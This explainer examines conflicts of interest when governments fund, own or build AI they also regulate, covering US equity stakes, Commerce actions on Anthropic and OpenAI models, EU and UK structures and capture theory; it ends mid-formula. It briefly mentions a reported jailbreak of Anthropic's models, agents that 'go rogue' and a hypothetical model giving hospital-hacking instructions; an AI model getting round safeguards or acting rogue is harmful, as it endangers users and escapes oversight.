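# Regulatory independence when a state regulates AI systems it builds or owns

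## What does it mean for a government to regulate its own AI?

A government regulates its own AI when its regulators must also apply its AI rules to systems that the same government funds, owns, uses or builds. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many states have written laws and safety standards for large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text and computer code from very large bodies of writing. Some states have also funded such models, invested in the companies that make them, or built their own. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, describes governments that build AI as "market participants, rather than regulators", but adds that some are both. In those cases, the regulator has the awkward task of treating its own government as it would treat anyone else. This difficulty matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models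 at or near the highest capability of their time.

### What a regulator does, and what makes it independent

A regulator is a public body that applies and enforces rules on others, whether or not it also writes them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, defines a regulator more formally in *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) as an entity authorised by statute to impose obligations through legal powers such as licensing, inspection and enforcement.

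An AI regulator, or the legislature above it, might write a rule that developers must check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator's staff would test the model or review the developer's own tests, then license it for release, perhaps with conditions. If something went wrong later, they would investigate by demanding records and questioning engineers, and punish any breach they found with a fine or an order to withdraw the model. All of this involves judgement about which model to inspect first, how many failures on a test are too many, and whether a breach deserves a warning or a fine. A biased regulator therefore seldom needs to break the law, because it can inspect late, accept a weak explanation, or leave an investigation unfinished.

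Some bodies do only part of this work. An institute that tests models but cannot block a release is an evaluator, and its findings have force only if someone else acts on them.

The OECD expects ministers, parliaments, companies and citizens to talk to independent regulators, but it distinguishes due from undue influence. In some countries, ministers send the regulator a formal statement of what they expect from it. The OECD thinks such a statement can help when it gives general direction, and can do harm when it suggests outcomes on technical questions that are the regulator's to decide. For example, a minister may properly tell an AI regulator to put children's safety first, but not to approve a particular model.

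Formal independence is the protection a regulator has in law, such as fixed terms of office, a separate budget and a ban on instructions from ministers. Independence in practice is how free its decisions are from government and industry pressure. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) measured the two separately in *The independence of regulatory authorities*. Their legal measures included how long an agency's head serves, who can dismiss that person and who can overturn the agency's decisions. Their practical measures were how often people move between the agency and the government or industry, how often the two sides meet, and whether party loyalty decides nominations. Across 16 European regulators of finance, telecommunications and competition, legal protection explained only about 5% of the variation in practical independence from politicians, a link too weak to tell from chance. Germany's financial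 regulator was more independent in practice than in law, and Sweden's was less. The sample is small and none of the agencies regulated AI, but the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a regulator's independence from its statute alone.

States also grant formal independence unevenly across sectors. The OECD reports that 87% of energy regulators in its member countries are independent, compared with 50% of air transport regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti report that energy, telecommunications and financial regulators have consistently stronger legal protection than food safety and environmental regulators. AI safety seems closer to food safety than to electricity pricing, so a legislature that followed this pattern would probably give its AI regulator fairly weak protection.

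### Why states want models of their own

A national model programme is a government scheme to fund, commission or build AI models under domestic control. The usual slogan for this aim is "AI sovereignty". In *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, lists its goals as national security, economic competitiveness, oversight of AI systems, and AI that reflects local language and values. Some governments want every component to be domestic, which most countries cannot afford. Others want only enough control to have some choice about whom they depend on.

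Governments most often cite language and culture as reasons for building their own AI, according to Chavez. He gives the example of a model from Taiwan's national academy that answered with China's National Day when asked for the date of National Day. Fear of losing access is another motive. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 study of export controls on frontier AI, considers how states that host the leading laboratories could withdraw access from countries that depend on them. Governments also hope that a home-grown model will attract engineers and investors and earn them a seat in international talks on AI.

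None of these aims requires the state to own the model. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio, in *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), made this objection to a party programme that called for "state-run" AI, arguing that private Italian or European companies could in theory keep data under national rules and make their systems open to checks. A state that wants domestic AI can therefore choose how closely involved to be, and that choice largely determines how hard the regulator's job will be.

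### The roles that a state can hold

A state can stand in seven different relations to an AI system.

| Role | What the state does | What a strict decision against the system could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Gives grants, tax relief or computing time to developers | The money already spent, and credit for the programme |
| Shareholder | Holds part or all of a company that develops AI | Share value and dividends |
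| Builder | Trains or adapts a model in a ministry, agency or public laboratory | The product, the timetable and its own reputation |
| Customer or user | Buys AI systems, or runs them in public services, policing or defence | A working service, and the price of a replacement |
| Rule-writer | Drafts laws, standards and guidance | Little, unless it also holds one of the roles above |
| Evaluator | Tests models and reports the results | Little, unless it also holds one of the roles above |
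| Enforcer | Licenses, investigates, orders changes and punishes | Little, unless it also holds one of the roles above |

A government that funds, owns, builds or uses an AI system has a stake in it. If the same government also writes the rules for that system, tests it or enforces the rules, it has a conflict of interest, whatever its officials intend. When the press reported preliminary talks about a US government stake of 5% in OpenAI, Axios observed in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that such a stake would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

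The size of a government's stake depends on the form its involvement takes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways a government might set up a national project: nationalising domestic developers, running its own project, or partnering with private companies. The customer's role is unusual because it gives a government influence as well as a stake, since the government can refuse to buy from a company that does not meet its standards. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists such procurement rules as regulatory instruments, alongside technical standards. This influence is weaker when one ministry buys from another.

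### How the roles add up: an invented country

Suppose the science ministry of a small country called Orlania gives a university a grant of two million euros to build a language model for Orlanian, which foreign models handle badly. If the model is poor, the ministry loses little. Two years later the researchers start a company, and the state investment fund takes a fifth of the shares. The health service and the tax office sign contracts with the company, so the state is now a customer of a firm it partly owns.

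Meanwhile, parliament passes an AI safety act. The digital ministry employs nearly everyone in government who understands AI, so parliament asks it to draft the detailed standards, sets up a testing laboratory inside it, and gives its inspectors the power to issue fines. Then the government decides that a small company is too fragile for the health service to depend on, and the digital ministry trains a larger model itself, using a public supercomputer and public records. Each decision has a sensible reason, but together they have put all seven roles in one government, and most of them in one ministry.

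A month before the launch, the laboratory finds that the new model will give working instructions for breaking into hospital computers if a user presses it. Under the act, the inspectors must block any model with such a fault until the developer repairs it. But the inspectors report to a director, the director reports to the minister, and the minister has announced the launch date. The tax office has already begun to switch off its old system. The model can go out on time without anyone taking a bribe or giving an improper order, because the director can accept a filter that catches most of the dangerous requests, or record the fault as minor and promise to return to it.

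If a foreign company had submitted a model with the same fault, the same officials would have had no reason to hesitate. They might even have had a reason to be too strict, since a ban would remove a competitor to Orlania's own model. Competitive neutrality, the principle that public and private competitors face the same rules and enforcement, is meant to prevent both leniency toward the state's model and undue strictness toward its competitors. The OECD considers it especially important that decisions be made at arm's length from politics where one framework covers both government and private bodies.

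### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Orlania's problem differs from the usual worry about weak regulators, which is pressure from industry. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the idea, that industries as a rule acquire regulation and benefit from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. In this kind of capture, the state owns none of what it regulates, and the pressure comes from outside, through lobbying, the promise of a later job, or dependence on the companies' expertise.

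A different problem arises when one ministry both promotes and polices an industry. Even if the companies are all private and never lobby anyone, the minister wants the industry to grow, and every strict decision counts against that goal. The standard remedy is functional separation, which places the promotion or ownership of an activity and its regulation in different bodies or chains of command. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) instead proposes a single authority for AI risk inside the US Department of Commerce, arguing that keeping industry opportunity and risk management in one department would allow a "holistic, proportionate approach". This is a serious argument where expertise is scarce, as it was in Orlania. But the investor Jaan Tallinn described friction between the two roles at a conference in India in 2026. According to *Why Sovereign AI Demands More Than Just Data Centers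 and Chips* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), he pointed to governments that want their AI companies to win but must also impose export controls and safety limits on them.

When a state regulates a system that it owns or runs, the regulated party is itself part of the government. This is common. Hood, James and colleagues (1998), in *Regulation Inside Government*, judged the oversight of British public bodies by other public bodies to be comparable in scale to the regulation of business. Theorists have paid it less attention. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, note that the leading theories assume the regulated party is a profit-seeking company, whereas a public agency has more reason to take its complaint to politicians and may respond less to the usual penalties. They found that public bodies broke the rules of two American environmental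 laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized, which suggests that the difference has practical effects.

The remedies only partly work when a government regulates its own AI. Strict lobbying rules would not have helped Orlania's inspectors, because no lobbyist was involved. Moving the inspectors to a separate agency would have helped, since the minister who launched the model would no longer have been their superior. But the new agency and the digital ministry would still have answered to the same cabinet, which could have cut the agency's budget or replaced its head.

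In economics and political science, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your aims. When politicians delegate work to a regulator, they are the principal and the regulator is the agent. Gilardi and Maggetti point out that no law can spell out all of the agent's duties in advance, and that constant monitoring would cost too much. A state that builds AI has this problem twice, because the ministry that trains the model is also an agent, and it knows more about the model than the cabinet or the regulator does.

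A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. When European governments opened their state telephone and electricity monopolies to competition, private investors needed assurance that the rules would not favour the old monopolist, and an independent regulator was one way to give it. A government that promises to hold its own AI model to the law also needs to be believed. Its promise is less credible if a minister can quietly overrule the regulator, because the government then loses almost nothing by breaking it.

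### Why impartial enforcement matters for safety

The harm a lenient regulator could allow depends on the kind of model. Many national models are small. The first version of Singapore's SEA-LION, a government-funded family of models for Southeast Asian languages, had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The more likely harm from such models is a wrong or unfair decision in a public office. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* warns that a model that learns from old administrative records can repeat the discrimination in them. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, observed at the same conference in India that citizens are badly placed to protect themselves. Someone claiming a benefit or applying for a visa usually cannot go elsewhere, unlike a customer who dislikes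 a company's chatbot.

With frontier AI, the fear is large-scale misuse or loss of control, and leniency towards one developer could be enough to allow either. Nat Purser of the American advocacy group Public Knowledge worries that a government that has invested in an AI company may hesitate to enforce safety rules that would lower the value of its stake (reported in Modern Diplomacy, *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?*, 2026). The danger grows if public projects absorb private ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that might eventually reduce the number of the world's largest training projects from perhaps four to one. It supports the idea but argues that such a project would need strong scrutiny from Congress and the courts to prevent misuse. A single project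 would also have no rival whose results could reveal its mistakes.

State involvement can also improve safety. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that publicly built AI complements regulation, because a public developer can show others good practice. Marcus compared government use of AI to "dogfooding", the software industry's word for using one's own product, because a state that runs AI in welfare or policing finds the gaps in its own rules. Both benefits seem real, and both depend on officials being free to report failures and on people outside the ministry hearing about them.

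Regulators have the most difficulty finding out about a government's AI systems in defence and intelligence, where even a system's existence can be secret. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions covering every public programme that deploys frontier models. Officials could classify the content of an entry, but not the fact that the entry exists.

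## Which governments now hold both roles over AI?

The United States, the European Commission and the United Kingdom each hold several of the roles that Orlania combined. The American record is by far the most extensive, because since 2025 the government has bought stakes in dozens of companies and decided when two AI laboratories could release their newest models. In Brussels and London, one political head is responsible both for funding domestic AI and for policing or testing AI, but this has so far caused no public dispute over a particular model. India is a weaker example.

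| Government | Who funds or owns AI, or the chips behind it | Who writes or enforces the rules, or tests models | Whom both answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Commerce Department, through shares in Intel and other companies | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The commerce secretary, then the president |
| European Commission | The Commission, through supercomputers and grants for model projects | The Commission's AI Office | The commissioner for technology, then all the commissioners together |
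| United Kingdom | The sovereign AI fund, in the science department | The AI Security Institute, in the same department, which tests models but cannot block them | The science secretary |
| India | The IT ministry, through computing subsidies and grants | The IT ministry, which sets policy | The IT minister |

### What the United States already owns

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. According to Intel's announcement, the money would come from funds the government had already awarded the company, consisting of $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme that supplies chips to the military. Intel must still deliver the military chips, so the government is now its shareholder as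 well as its subsidiser and customer.

The terms of the government's stake in Intel give officials little formal say. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also holds a warrant to buy a further 5% at $20 a share, but it can use this only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Other deals give the government more control, such as its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of that company's decisions.

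The way the government obtained the Intel shares suggests more influence than the terms do. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes materials for Intel's board disclosed in a shareholder lawsuit. They say a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Someone Primack does not identify also advised the finance chief that "rejection will have consequences", and that the board should weigh the benefits of having a friend in the administration, which could help Intel "including with customers". The full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request, but the board seems to have believed that it had little choice, because its regulator, funder and prospective shareholder could reward or punish it. Days before announcing the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive,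 Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China.

The agreement also removed a control that the government had held over Intel. The company had earlier received $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants, on terms that let the government claw back money and share in profits. The two sides cancelled those terms "to create permanency of capital", in Intel's words. The terms were part of a grant contract and were not safety rules, and the shares have since become worth far more than the grant. Even so, the government gave up one means of holding Intel to its promises as it became an owner.

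Intel makes chips, not AI models, so the stake does not make the United States part-owner of an AI system. It matters here mainly because the Commerce Department, which took the stake, also administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies foreigners may receive. Those controls decide where American chipmakers can sell their most advanced products, and Intel listed them, along with tariffs, among the risks to its business in the same announcement. The company also warned investors that Congress, the courts or the government itself might find the deal unauthorised or void.

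Intel was the beginning of a much larger programme. The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reported in December 2026 in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In August, the institute had counted 31 deals by three agencies, in fields from steel and rocket motors to quantum computing, in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*.

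Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed 29 deals worth $26.5 billion by June 2026, 16 of them made by the Commerce Department. In October, Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* listed 43 announced deals worth about $30 billion, including warrants the government may never use. Fortune (2026) found that nine of these deals, all in quantum computing and announced by the Commerce Department in a single week, were closer to term sheets than to signed contracts.

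This uncertainty makes it harder to check whether an agency is regulating a company too leniently because it owns part of it. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune that agencies report their holdings "in different ways" depending on the legal authority for each one, and a private think tank keeps the most complete public list. Jonathan Hillman, who maintains that list, told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

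Earlier administrations also bought shares in private companies, but usually in a war or a crisis and with the approval of Congress, as in the 2008 rescue of hundreds of banks. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, which opposes state ownership on principle, told CBS News that the current administration has acted without such approval. He also argued that a government with shares in some companies can no longer be a neutral referee between them and their competitors. Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, reported that the departments with stakes had themselves promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments. A department that keeps that promise cannot treat Intel and its competitors equally.

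### Stakes that are still only talk

A stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, would matter far more than the government's stake in Intel. Late in November 2026, Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about a stake and that "maybe I should do it". A few days later the news site Semafor quoted White House officials who wanted people to take the idea seriously. According to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, he had not raised it with the company as of 1 December. It is also unclear how a deal would work, because the government paid for its Intel shares with grants and has given Nvidia no equivalent funding.

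The idea of a federal stake in Nvidia has opponents inside the government. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia does not need government aid. Trump worried that the government could face claims of insider trading. His worry has some basis, because officials who decide whether Nvidia may sell a chip to China know the decision before other shareholders do, and it can move the share price a great deal.

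The US government already has a financial interest in Nvidia's exports. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes a January 2026 rule under which the Commerce Department's export bureau approves certain AI chip sales to China case by case, on condition that the US government receives a share of the proceeds. The rule gives the government no shares in Nvidia, but it means the government earns money from a sale only if it decides to grant the licence, which is a national security decision.

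Nvidia was also under investigation when the idea came up. Members of Congress were questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company had failed to monitor Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore, and so allowed smugglers to move its chips into China. The White House had just helped Huang regain his job after the board removed him, even though it owned no Nvidia shares. CBS News reports that Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, according to his financial disclosures. A White House spokesman said that outside institutions manage those investments independently. DeHaven thought the appearance was a problem even if that is true.

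OpenAI itself seems to have first suggested that the government take a stake in the company. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* relays a report by the news site NOTUS that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea with Trump in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. By June, officials had held preliminary talks with large AI companies about handing over shares voluntarily, perhaps to pay for a dividend to American households.

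The 5% figure appeared in a Financial Times report in early July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman's offer depended on Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta giving up similar stakes. The shares might go to sovereign funds such as Alaska's, which invests for the state and pays dividends to its residents. The talks were at a very early stage, and Congress would have to approve any deal.

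OpenAI presents public ownership as a way to spread the gains from AI, but the Financial Times described an attempt to clear political hurdles and pointed out that Trump had stopped attacking Intel's chief executive once the government owned part of the company. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, thought the stake could improve relations with the administration and head off a public backlash. Both motives could be sincere. If the second played any part, though, OpenAI was offering the government shares in the hope of easier treatment, and the conflict of interest would be part of what it wanted from the deal.

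No public evidence suggests that the offer became a deal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a source quoted by Reuters in July, who said Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House. Without Anthropic, Altman's condition that his rivals match the offer could not have been met. At the start of October, TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He answered "I might", but firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. In the same interview, he threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He was therefore speaking both as a possible owner of the two companies and as the person who would punish them. In late November, Mint still described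 the 5% proposal only as something Altman had discussed.

According to Modern Diplomacy, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced a bill shortly before June 2026 that would have the federal government acquire 50% of the leading AI companies, with voting rights and board seats, a far larger stake than Altman offered. PYMNTS reports that a sovereign wealth fund would hold the stake and that Altman had spoken with Sanders in the weeks before Altman's offer became known.

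The Intel deal, Altman's offer and the Sanders bill would each create a different problem for a regulator. The government's Intel shares give it a financial stake but almost no control. Altman's plan would also leave out board seats, and a separate fund might somewhat separate the shares from the officials who regulate the companies. Under Sanders's plan, public directors would help decide when a company releases a model, and public officials would then judge whether the release was safe. Supporters can argue that directors with access to internal test results would learn things no outside inspector could. That would be a gain if the directors could pass on what they learned and the inspectors did not work for the same people as the directors. The law creating a fund would have to require its separation from the regulator, and a bill about ownership could easily omit that requirement.

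### The government's power over the same companies

These existing and proposed stakes matter more because the government has considerable power over AI companies. In June 2026, it used that power against both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop every foreign national from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, but had given only verbal evidence of it.

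Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic had lost its product, so it had a strong motive to play down the jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the warning came from a trusted partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon. Unless the government publishes its evidence, nobody outside these organisations can judge whether the response was proportionate, and nobody can say whether the government would have treated a company in which it owned shares the same way.

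The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic thus came under obligations about its future models through a letter, while its competitors faced no identical rule.

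Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, also spoke to Altman.

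Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer and that about 20 partners had access at launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, stating that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the long-term default. On social media, Altman objected more bluntly to "the government picking the customers".

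None of this shows that the government favoured the company that had talked about giving it shares. OpenAI had raised the idea of public equity long before June, and officials restricted its model anyway. Anthropic received a legal order where OpenAI received a request, but Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, which may be enough to explain the difference. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos. Officials still had considerable room for favouritism, because they chose the method, the evidence and the list of permitted customers in each case and published no common standard for comparing their decisions.

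The government is also a customer of Anthropic, and in that role it wanted something different. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon classified the company as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The AZB. The same year, another department shut down Anthropic's newest models because their safeguards seemed too weak. Each department may have had good reasons, but a company that faces both actions has cause to wonder whether a safety order is only about safety, particularly when the officials who issue it give no details.

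The Commerce Department improvised by using export controls because the United States had no general licensing law for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Disagreements within the administration over how strict the review should be, and whether to make it mandatory, had delayed the order for weeks.

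The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Trump met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the end of the month, and the companies signed an agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security measures, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Outside auditors could be a useful check, since they work for neither the Commerce Department nor the White House. But a company can ignore a voluntary agreement without breaking any law, and the president who will choose the overseer has talked of the government buying shares in at least three of the signatories.

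Most of these lines of authority run through Howard Lutnick. He welcomed the government as a shareholder when Intel announced its deal, checked on the testing of GPT-5.6, and set out the terms on which Anthropic regained its models. He answers to Trump, who can dismiss him.

Congress is the main body outside this chain of command that can investigate it. In 2026, Democrats in both houses asked for documents on several of the stakes because they were concerned that no safeguards prevent the government's holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. Their party won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and DeHaven expects it to investigate the stakes in 2027. Committees can demand papers and summon officials, but only after the fact. In December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, threatened to subpoena Lutnick, who had gone back on an agreement to testify before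 the Senate Banking Committee. Lutnick then agreed again to appear.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, both funds and regulates AI. Under the EU's AI Act, it enforces the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them. The Commission's AI Office does this work. The office is part of the department for digital policy rather than a separate agency, and that department also helps run the EU's AI Factories, a network of publicly funded supercomputing centres where European companies and researchers can train models.

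The Commission also funds model-building, including OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres developing open language models for European languages. If a model from such a project reached the market without the documents the law requires, the AI Office would have to act against a project its own department had supported. The officials who fund models and those who enforce the law both answer to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner whose title covers "tech sovereignty" as well as security, and then to the 27 commissioners acting together.

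The Commission has a smaller stake in the AI developers it supports than the United States has in Intel, because it gives grants and computing time and does not expect dividends. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, a protection that no national ministry has. This should help when France or Germany has backed a developer, but not when the Commission itself has. The Commission's AI Office must also promote European AI, so its duties are in tension even when no grant is involved.

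No enforcement case against a model the Commission funded has become public, and the power to fine is only a few months old. The conflict is therefore structural, and there is no evidence yet of how officials would resolve it.

### The United Kingdom

The British government's AI testers and AI investors work in the same ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and answer to the same minister, the science secretary. The department's AI Security Institute studies the risks of the most advanced models and tests them, often before release. Anthropic named the institute among the organisations that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The department is also responsible for the sovereign AI fund, which backs British AI companies with public money.

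The institute only evaluates AI systems, and other bodies enforce the laws that affect AI in Britain. These include the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and Ofcom for online safety, which both have legal protection from ministers that the institute lacks. The British conflict is therefore narrower than the American one. It concerns what the institute chooses to test, how frankly it reports the results, and whether a minister who has praised a company as a national success would want to publish bad news about it.

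In practice the overlap may be small for now. The institute concentrates on frontier models, which are made mostly by American companies far too large for the fund to buy. The overlap would grow if a company in the fund's portfolio began to train frontier models, or if Parliament gave the institute power to enforce rules but kept it inside the department.

### Where the evidence is thinner

Indonesia has the largest state holding in this group. Danantara, which holds the government's shares in other state-owned companies, manages nearly $1 trillion in assets, about 71% of the country's GDP, according to Modern Diplomacy. It is directing money into data centres and into the nickel and copper processing that chipmaking needs. In that article, Indonesian technology professional Raditio Ghifiardi argues that Danantara is both owner and regulator because it also took over functions from a ministry.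 He asks where a citizen would take a complaint about an unsafe model if the body responsible depended on the developer's dividends. His article is an opinion piece and does not identify any AI rule that Danantara enforces. It shows that the state is a powerful owner with some policy functions, but not that an AI regulator owns AI.

In 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up HUMAIN, an AI company whose work ranges from data centres to Arabic language models. Its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, so any ministry or agency that disciplined HUMAIN would be disciplining a company chaired by the head of its own government.

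India's IT ministry sets AI policy, and the national AI programme gives developers computing subsidies and grants but takes no shares in them. Ghifiardi regards this as an arm's-length arrangement, which it is compared with Indonesia's. But the ministry still has an interest, as a funder, in the models its policies govern.

The United Arab Emirates created MGX, an AI investment vehicle that Ghifiardi values at $100 billion, and a state council on AI shapes the country's rules. In China, the Cyberspace Administration vets chatbots before the public can use them, and state-owned funds invest in some of the companies that build them.

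Ghifiardi contrasts these countries with two that tried to separate the roles earlier. Brazil channels its 23 billion reais of AI investment through its national development bank, while the data-protection authority and a Senate bill deal with regulation. South Africa's 2024 policy framework would assign policy to the communications ministry and enforcement to the separate Information Regulator, but this division has not yet been put into practice.

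## Why might a regulator go easier on its own government?

No public record yet shows an official sparing an AI company because the state held its shares. The reasons to expect such leniency come from theories about private companies. These theories need adjusting when the state owns the company or the model, and some adjustments strengthen the case for expecting leniency while others weaken it.

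### Capture from the inside

Stigler began *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) with the state's power to compel, which no company has. An industry can try to use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. He thought most industries would prefer limits on competitors to subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then share them.

Industries can get favours from government in a democracy because few people outside them have a reason to pay attention. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. Each consumer paid too little to make it worth learning about them, while the refiners knew what the quotas were worth and could reward a political party with votes, money and campaign work.

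Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set tighter limits where freight travelled short distances, because railroads there had most to fear from trucks, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent support for the theory on one kind of rule, but it is far from enough to show that industries run regulation in general. A writer in ProMarket who admires Stigler's article still thinks he "overclaims" in its most famous sentence.

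The economist Sam Peltzman offered a less absolute version in 1976. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, recount that consumer groups had by then become powerful enough that business plainly did not always win. In Peltzman's model, a politician sets a price p to gain as much support as possible. Consumers' support falls as the price rises, and the industry's support rises with its profit π, so total support can be written M(p, π). The politician raises the price until the next small increase would lose as much support as it gained, which usually happens somewhere between the competitive price and the monopoly price. If p stands for the laxity of a safety rule instead of a price, the same reasoning produces a rule looser than the public would like and stricter than the industry would like.

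State ownership changes this balance because the government receives part of the industry's profit, while the politician still gains the industry's support. Everything else being equal, this makes the rule looser.

Ownership also makes regulatory capture much easier. In Stigler's account, an industry has to organise, persuade members who would rather let others pay, and find a political party willing to help. A ministry with its own AI model can skip these steps because its minister already sits in the cabinet.

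Stigler saw little point in appealing to officials' consciences. Economists had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured the American railroads it regulated. He replied that they might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought the commission would change only if its political support changed and its members' rewards no longer depended on their services to the railroads. By the same logic, urging Orlania's inspectors to be brave would have done little good while their careers depended on the minister.

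A government can also favour its own model through strict rules that apply to everyone. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later view that even rules with safety benefits can hurt competition. A large company can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective much more easily than a small one can, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many small American banks out of business. A government that pays for its own model's safety tests from the budget might welcome expensive tests for everyone. Such a rule would look impartial and might even be good, but it would still favour the state's model.

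### What the regulator can keep to itself

Capture theory in this form gives little attention to what a regulator's superiors can see. Laffont and Tirole made this central to a model in a 1991 journal article. The model has three parties: a company, a regulatory agency, and a legislature, which they call Congress. The company knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress, which pays the company's costs, does not. The agency investigates and either learns the truth or learns nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can falsely report that it found nothing.

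A company with cheap technology profits from Congress's ignorance. It can pass for an expensive one, work less hard at cutting costs and keep the difference. If this secret is worth R dollars to the company, it will spend up to R to keep the agency quiet. But rewarding officials is wasteful, because bribery is a crime and a favour is often worth less to the official than it costs the company. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that the company must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency the equivalent of one dollar. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus B for reporting evidence, as long as

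(1 + λ) × B ≥ R

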